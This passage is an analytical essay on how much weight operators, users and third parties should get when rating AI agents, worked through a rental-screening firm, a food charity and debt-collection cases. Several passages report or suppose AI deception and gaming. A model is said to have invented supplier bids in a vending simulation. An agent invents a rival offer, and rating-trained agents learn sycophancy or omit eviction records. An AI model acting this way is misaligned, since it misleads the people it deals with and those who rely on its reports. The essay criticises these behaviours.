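In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) estimated the preferences of 2,387 people from their choices between AI replies, then calculated how each person would fare under different rules. Some people would have been worse off than if the model had picked replies at random. This happened when the model maximized the average benefit, when it learned from everyone's pooled comparisons, and when a person drawn by lot decided each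 question.

Setting a minimum benefit for everyone prevented that harm but lowered the average, and the loss grew as the minimum rose. Most of this loss came from a few people whose preferences conflicted with nearly everyone else's. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that setting a minimum is equivalent to using a weighted average that gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. A developer who sets a minimum is therefore still using weights, but the data determine who gets the extra weight. The researchers did not train a new AI system, and their calculations assume that a short list of features can describe what people want from a reply.

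They also found that resisting manipulation involves a trade-off. If the rule settles each question by a vote, people can't gain by misreporting their preferences, because a vote doesn't let them exaggerate how strongly they feel. But for the same reason, a vote can't take account of a small group that would suffer badly.

Asking people which replies they would accept, rather than which one they prefer, can avoid some of the conflict between groups. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) found that people often considered several replies to the same prompt acceptable. Recording only the majority's favorite discarded most of that agreement, and one kind of reply lost four-fifths of its acceptances. A developer who asks what people would accept may find a reply that satisfies groups with different favorites.

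### Showing each group's scores separately

Workplace reviews mostly avoid these problems by reporting each group's scores separately and leaving the manager or a coach to work out what they mean. Jackson and colleagues defend this practice because scores are much less reliable when differences between groups count as error. They advise companies to average the ratings within each group but not across groups, except as a rough indication of general performance.

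Separate scores suit a developmental review because nobody has to choose anything. The manager can work on being clearer to subordinates and faster for the boss. The software firm can use its scores in the same way. Its engineers can see from the applicants' 1.5 where to start on version A, which they couldn't see from an overall score of 3.60.

But the firm still has to release one version, as an employer has to promote one manager. If it looks only at separate scores, whoever makes the decision will combine them mentally, with weights that nobody else can see or challenge. Burke and colleagues describe several ways to turn separate scores into a decision. One is to have experts compare whole sets of scores, such as A's and B's, and then infer the rule behind the experts' answers. Another starts by removing any system that is worse than some other system for every group, which requires no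 weights. The firm could drop the two inferior variants of B this way, but not A, B or C, since each of these beats the others for at least one group.

The firm can also calculate how much the decision depends on the weights. Suppose landlords and clerks split equally whatever weight applicants don't get. A wins if the applicants' share is below about 22%, B wins if it is between that and 60%, and C wins if it is higher. People who disagree about whether applicants should get a quarter or half of the weight can therefore still agree to release B.

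## How much operators, users and third parties should count

The software firm's choice between versions of its screening agent depends on how much weight it gives applicants, so it needs a reason for the weight it picks. The rulebooks that AI developers publish for their models don't supply one. Their ranking of operators above users covers whose instructions a model should follow, not whose experience should count in judging what the model did. A rejected applicant has no right to give the landlord's agent orders, yet may be the only person who can tell whether its letter explained anything.

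### Whose instructions come first

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all put their own rules first, the operator second and the user third.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* places more trust in Anthropic than in operators, and more in operators than in users, though this order is rough and has exceptions. A landlord who deploys the model as an operator may restrict it to questions about leases but may not turn it against the clerks who use it. Whatever the landlord's instructions, the model should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Anyone outside these three groups can't instruct the model. If an applicant's email contains the line "approve this application", the model should treat the line as information about the email. It should still treat such people decently and not harm or deceive them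 on the landlord's behalf.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a chain of command that runs from the company's platform rules to developers (its term for operators) and then to users. One of the three aims in OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* is to prevent serious harm "to users or others", which includes third parties. An earlier version of the rules, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), also warns of third parties who mislead the model with malicious instructions hidden in a website. OpenAI adds that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. On this view, a model shouldn't drop a landlord's lawful instruction merely because applicants as a whole would be better off.

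Microsoft released its 37-page Humanist AI Code of Conduct on September 14, 2026, as Revell reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). The code is still a draft, and the company does not yet train models on it. According to Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, the code ranks first, operators' policies second and users' preferences third. A model should fail at a task if it could succeed only by meaningfully violating the code. Third parties have no rank here either, so only the code or the law, which the ranking does not change, can protect them. Microsoft's *AI Code of Conduct*, a separate set of terms for customers, forbids them to use its AI services to harm individuals, organizations or society.

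### Why a ranking of instructions gives no weights

Ranking operators, users and third parties doesn't determine how much each group should count. Weights of 50% for operators, 49% for users and 1% for third parties fit the ranking, and so do weights of 98%, 1% and 1%.

Taking the order literally would be worse. When two instructions conflict, the higher one generally wins outright, so a firm that treated scores the same way would use users' ratings only to break ties between operators. The landlords gave version A 4.5 and version B 4.0, so A would win. A would still win if the landlords' scores were 4.01 and 4.00 and every clerk hated it. This rule makes sense for conflicting instructions because the agent has to do one thing or the other, but ratings are evidence, and a slight preference among the landlords doesn't cancel strong evidence from the clerks.

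GPT-4o's sycophancy illustrates how little a party's rank in the chain of command has to do with how much its feedback counts in training. Users come last in OpenAI's chain of command, and *SpecEval* (2025) points out that the company says its Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy. Neither rule limited the weight of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, because that depended on the design of the reward.

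The ranking does help a developer interpret a score. A clerk might give the agent a 1 for discussing only leases, as the landlord had instructed, in which case the complaint is really about the landlord. If a landlord gives the agent a 1 for refusing to lie to applicants, a developer whose rules forbid the lie should count the refusal as a success.

### Grounds for giving a group more weight

The weight given to a rating can reflect how reliable the rating is or how much the rater's interests matter, and these often conflict. An applicant may lose an apartment because the agent misread their foreign credit record, yet still give the agent's courteous letter a 4 because they don't know about the mistake. The applicant's interests deserve a lot of weight, but giving the 4 a lot of weight would only make the agent look better.

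**Knowledge of the behavior** is a reason to give someone's rating more weight, because ratings are useful to the extent that they reflect what the system did. But each group knows different things. A landlord with the logs knows how often the agent broke the income rule, and an applicant knows whether the letter made sense, so the weights can't come from a single ranking of who knows most. Choosing people for their knowledge also tends to favor professionals. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, a 2026 study of Avola, a system that a municipality uses to put its policies into practice, gathered views from municipal staff, the municipal ombudsman and civil society organizations, chosen for their expertise in governing such systems and their understanding of the effects on citizens. An ombudsman may well know more about those effects than any one citizen, but hears mainly from people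 who complain.

**The size of someone's stake** is a reason to care about their interests. Suppose the agent saves clerks two minutes on each of 3,000 applications, or 100 hours in all, and wrongly rejects six applicants, who each spend another 40 hours looking for a home. The six lose 240 hours in total, more than the clerks gain. But if all 3,000 applicants got extra weight as a group, almost all of it would go to people with no such loss. Stakes are also easy to exaggerate, because often nobody else can check them.

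**Counting everyone once** treats no one as more important than anyone else, but the result depends on who gets counted. The firm's panel had 980 clerks and 10 applicants, so applicants had 1% of the weight. If each of the ten landlords turns down 1,800 applicants a year, counting everyone the agent affects would include 18,000 applicants and give them 95%. Counting hours spent with the agent would shift the weight back to the clerks. Head counts also let a small convenience for many people outweigh a disaster for a few.

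**Consent and the ability to leave** matter because people who can leave have another way of being heard. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (Hirschman, 1970) describes two responses open to a dissatisfied customer, leaving and complaining. A landlord who dislikes an AI agent can cancel the subscription, and the firm will notice the lost revenue without a survey. Rental applicants who deal with it have no subscription to cancel. If a survey is their only way of being heard, it seems fair to give their answers more weight in it. But the freedom to leave varies within groups as much as between them. Someone who tries a chatbot for fun can delete it, while a clerk who has to use one at work would have to quit the job. Consent also covers only what people understood when they gave it, so a borrower who signed a loan agreement in 2021 did not agree to phone calls from an AI.

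**Responsibility for the deployment** is a reason to give the operator's judgment more weight. Microsoft's draft, according to Hennis, makes operators responsible for the appropriate use of the models they deploy. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes new chapters in its internal standard that separate developers' duties from deployers'. It would be unfair to hold a landlord liable for what an agent does and give the landlord no say over it. Liability justifies control, such as the power to switch the agent off, but it doesn't make the landlord a better judge of the agent's behavior. It also gives the landlord a motive to find nothing wrong, just as a restaurant's responsibility for its own kitchen is a reason to have someone else inspect it.

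### Weak voices and the groups that managers heed

Another reason to give a group extra weight is that companies would otherwise ignore it. In *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience*, Mitchell, Agle and Wood (1997) proposed that managers pay attention to a group according to how many of three attributes they think it has. A group has power if it can make the firm do something it otherwise wouldn't, legitimacy if its claim is proper by the standards of the society around it, and urgency if its claim is pressing and matters a great deal to the group. Agle, Mitchell and Sonnenfeld (1999) surveyed the chief executives of 80 large American firms and found broad support for the idea.

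A landlord who threatens to cancel because a bug is holding up leases has power as well as a legitimate and urgent claim. A wrongly rejected applicant has such a claim but no power, and Mitchell and colleagues call such people "dependent" stakeholders. Their example is the residents of Prince William Sound, who had to rely on the state government and the courts to press their claims after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. A regulator or a newspaper might press applicants' claims for them.

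The theory describes whom managers listen to, rather than whom they should, so it is most useful here for prediction. If a company never decides how much weight to give each group's judgments, it will probably give the most weight to those of the customers who pay it.

Giving applicants extra weight could correct that, but an applicant can lack power over the firm and still have a bad claim, like a fraudster whose forged payslip the agent spotted. Somebody has to judge which claims are legitimate before giving them extra weight, and if the firm does the judging, it can dismiss inconvenient ones. When the problem is that few applicants respond, the firm should ask a random sample of them instead of giving more weight to the few answers it has. Extra weight makes sense only when the firm has collected applicants' answers properly and would otherwise ignore them.

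### Whether everyone affected should have a say

Political philosophers have debated a more ambitious principle, that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, applies it to the question of who should belong to a democracy. A vote can't settle that question, because somebody would first have to decide who votes on it. Goodin defends the principle but finds it circular in a similar way, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who votes. Goodin argues that the solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which for a government means including almost everybody in the world.

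The screening firm has a small version of this problem. Suppose version A would wrongly reject people with foreign credit records, and version B would wrongly reject nurses on short contracts. The firm's choice of version determines which group suffers, so it would have to hear from both groups before choosing. For a general-purpose chatbot, the people it might affect would again include almost everyone.

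Critics doubt that being affected is enough to earn a say. Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), imagines four men who propose marriage to the same woman. Her answer will greatly affect all four, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. Abizadeh's *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008) bases the claim on coercion instead, arguing that a state owes foreigners a say over its border controls because it uses force against them. By that test, someone who loses benefits because of a public agency's AI may have a stronger claim than a rental applicant turned down by one of many landlords.

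Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, propose that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. This would give a wrongly rejected applicant more influence than a mildly annoyed clerk, which seems right. But the firm would have to measure the stakes.

This debate is about power over decisions, and a rating gives people less power than a vote. The firm can listen to affected groups without letting them decide. I therefore read the principle as a good reason to collect judgments from every affected group, but as almost no help in deciding how to weight them.

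### Weights that people chose for a food charity

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) had to set numbers for how much each group should count. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers drive surplus food from donors such as grocery stores to recipient organizations such as food pantries. Staff had to decide where each donation went. The researchers invited staff, donors, volunteers and people from recipient organizations to help build an algorithm that would recommend a recipient for each donation.

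Each participant built a model of their own views. They chose between pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors like distance, local poverty and time since the last donation, and a program inferred their priorities from these choices. They could also write a scoring rule by hand, then pick whichever model represented them better. When a donation comes in, each person's model ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines these rankings into one (*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, 2026).

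The participants also said how much each group's votes should count. Their average answers became the weights:

| Group | Share of the vote |
| --- | --- |
| 412 Food Rescue staff | 46% |
| Recipient organizations | 24% |
| Volunteers | 19% |
| Donors | 11% |

Staff were given the most weight mainly for their knowledge, since they see the whole operation. Recipient organizations know what their clients need and are affected by the result. The case for giving donors weight was the weakest, because their part largely ends when the food leaves the store.

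In a test on past donations, the algorithm favored poorer areas with worse access to food more than staff had, without making volunteers drive noticeably farther. Participants felt that their models represented them, and the exercise exposed inconsistencies in how staff had been making decisions. *The Right to AI* (2025) concludes from this project and a similar one that people are more inclined to trust an AI tool when they understand how and why it uses certain data. It also warns that people tire of being consulted repeatedly without results.

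These results can't show that 46% was the right share for staff, because a consistent algorithm might have favored poorer areas under many other weights. A group's share also doesn't directly determine its power. If each group voted as a bloc on two options, donors with 11% would have as much power as recipient organizations with 24%. Either group could give the staff a majority, and either would need both of the other non-staff groups to outvote the staff.

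The people who eat the food, who perhaps have the largest stake, had no group of their own. Recipient organizations represented them, and probably know a good deal about what they need. Asking the participants to set the weights couldn't give these people a direct say, because the researchers had to choose the participants first.

### One weight per group, or a weight for each question

412 Food Rescue needed one set of weights because every decision had a single answer, the organization that would get the food. Ratings of an AI system usually cover several questions, and the weights can change from one to the next. For the landlord's agent, they might look like this:

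| Question | Landlords | Clerks | Applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did the agent apply the landlord's rules reliably? | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Did its drafts save work? | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Did its letter explain how to correct a mistake? | 0% | 20% | 80% |

If each group's judgment had a weight of one third on every question, an applicant's guess about whether the drafts saved work would count as much as a clerk's experience of using them. Setting the weights separately for each question avoids this. It also deals with the main objection to weighting groups by their knowledge, which was that each group knows different things. Workplace research gives this approach some support, since Hoffman and Woehr found that different groups' views were related to different skills.

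But the same research contains the best argument against them. Jackson and colleagues found that raters mostly apply one overall impression to every quality on a form. If an applicant who is angry about a rejection gives a 1 to every question, the 80% weight on the third question is applied to a score that reflects that anger. This should affect factual questions less, because "Did the letter give an address for corrections?" leaves less room for a general impression than "How fair was the letter?"

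If each group's weight varies by question, the firm must also decide how much each question counts. If the question about correcting mistakes makes up only 10% of the total score, applicants' 80% share of that question gives them only 8% of the total. Whoever writes the questions has power too. A landlord, for example, is unlikely to include one on whether the income rule is fair.

One remedy is to settle these choices publicly before anyone knows whom they will favor. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a way of dividing a shared budget in which the community first decides how much each field of impact should count. The algorithm then allocates the money, and each participant gets a receipt showing how their virtual share was spent. A screening firm could publish its questions and weights before testing the three versions, which would at least prevent it from picking the weights that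 make its favorite win.

### Debt collectors, negotiators and unwelcome truths

Both methods run into trouble when an agent's job is to do something that a person on the other side won't like.

Take an AI agent that phones people about overdue debts. The person who answers is talking to the agent and is therefore a user by definition, although the agent works for the lender. A fixed weight for users would reward the agent for pleasing debtors, and the easiest way to please them is not to ask for the money. Suppose debtors give these average scores to three agents:

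| What the agent does | Debtors' average score |
| --- | --- |
| States the debt correctly and offers a payment plan | 2.1 |
| Threatens the debtor with arrest | 1.4 |
| Never mentions the debt | 4.0 |

The best-liked agent isn't doing its job. The first agent's score of 2.1 mostly reflects how unpleasant it is to owe money, so the lender can't conclude from it that the agent did anything wrong.

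Asking debtors what happened works better than reclassifying them as third parties and asking only about harm, because anyone who has to pay $900 may feel harmed. US law forbids debt collection agencies to harass people, lie about what they owe or falsely threaten them with arrest, and it normally bars calls before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. A debtor can say whether the agent did any of these things, and a recording can usually confirm it. The lender should take such a report very seriously, even if it gives the debtor's satisfaction no weight.

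Suppose an AI agent is buying a used car for someone who would pay up to $10,000, from a seller who would accept $8,000. At a price of $8,500, the buyer gains $1,500 and the seller gains $500. If the agent is scored on a weighted sum of the two gains, equal weights make every price between $8,000 and $10,000 equally good, because the gains always add up to $2,000. If the buyer's gain has slightly more weight, the agent scores best by paying $8,000, and if the seller's has slightly more, it scores best by paying $10,000. Adjusting the weights therefore can't produce an agent that bargains hard for the buyer but still treats the seller decently.

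The seller may also be satisfied with an agent that deceived them. An agent might get the price down from $9,000 to $8,300 by inventing a rival offer, as Claude Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers in the vending simulation. A seller who never finds out may be quite content, while one whom an honest agent bargained down to the same price may be annoyed. If satisfaction counted, the lying agent would then score higher than the honest one. The agent owes the seller the truth about its offers, and checking its messages against the offers that existed would measure that directly, without a score from the seller.

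A truthful but unwelcome report is the hardest of these cases, because the person it concerns may still have a good objection. Suppose the landlord's agent reports that an applicant's previous landlord filed for eviction in 2023, and the applicant rates the report 1 out of 5. If the developer trained the agent to raise applicants' ratings, it could learn to leave out eviction filings, which would mislead the landlord and be unfair to other applicants.

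But the applicant may also know that the court dismissed the case. Then the report is true but misleading, and neither the landlord nor the clerk would have noticed. The applicant might also object on privacy grounds, for example if the agent had accurately reported their illness. US law on tenant screening reports makes a similar distinction. Applicants can dispute inaccurate or incomplete information, and the screening company must investigate, but they can't have an accurate and complete record removed just because it hurts them, though most negative records must be removed after seven years. The landlord can't tell from a low score which kind of case this is, so they have to read the objection and check it.

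### A minimum standard instead of satisfaction

These cases suggest that an AI system owes third parties a minimum standard of treatment but doesn't have to satisfy them. The debtor is entitled to a truthful call at a reasonable hour, the seller to honest offers and the applicant to an accurate file. Beyond that, the agent may serve the person it works for. This fits the developers' rulebooks, which protect outsiders from harm without giving them a rank, and it matches how people judge human professionals. People don't expect a lawyer to please the other side, but a lawyer who forges a document for a client has wronged the other side, even if the client is pleased.

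I think this is mostly right, and it explains why third parties' average scores are a poor target for training, but it leaves some things out.

A minimum standard for the treatment of third parties doesn't distinguish between AI agents that meet it. Suppose two debt collection agents both obey the law and recover the same amount, but one lets debtors choose the day of the month on which they pay. The standard gives the lender no reason to prefer that agent, although it is better for debtors and costs the lender no more. Third parties' preferences should at least break ties. Giving them a small weight above the minimum would also favor changes that help debtors a lot and cost the lender a little. The weight would have to be small enough that the agent doesn't learn to stop asking for money.

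A fixed standard also covers only harms that someone has thought of. When the agent wastes ten minutes for each of 2,000 former landlords, it may break no rule. Low scores from many of them would be a sensible reason to look for a missing rule, though they wouldn't prove that one was needed.

If the landlord alone writes the standard, the standard may require only that the agent send a letter. Applicants would probably ask for the reason, the document that decided the case and a way to correct it, and some would ask for things that no landlord could provide. Applicants know what goes wrong, have a large stake and lack other influence, which are all reasons to give them a large part in writing the standard. The objection that they merely dislike the outcome is also weaker here, because they can help write the rules before anyone knows whom the agent will reject.

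The screening firm shouldn't rule out version A solely because applicants gave it a score of 1.5. But disappointment at being turned down doesn't easily explain that score, because the same ten applicants gave version B 3.4. A's letters may conceal the reason for a rejection, in which case A falls below any reasonable minimum and the firm should reject it, however much the clerks like it. Or A may state the reason bluntly while B obscures it with kind words, in which case B needs fixing. The firm should read the letters before it releases either version.
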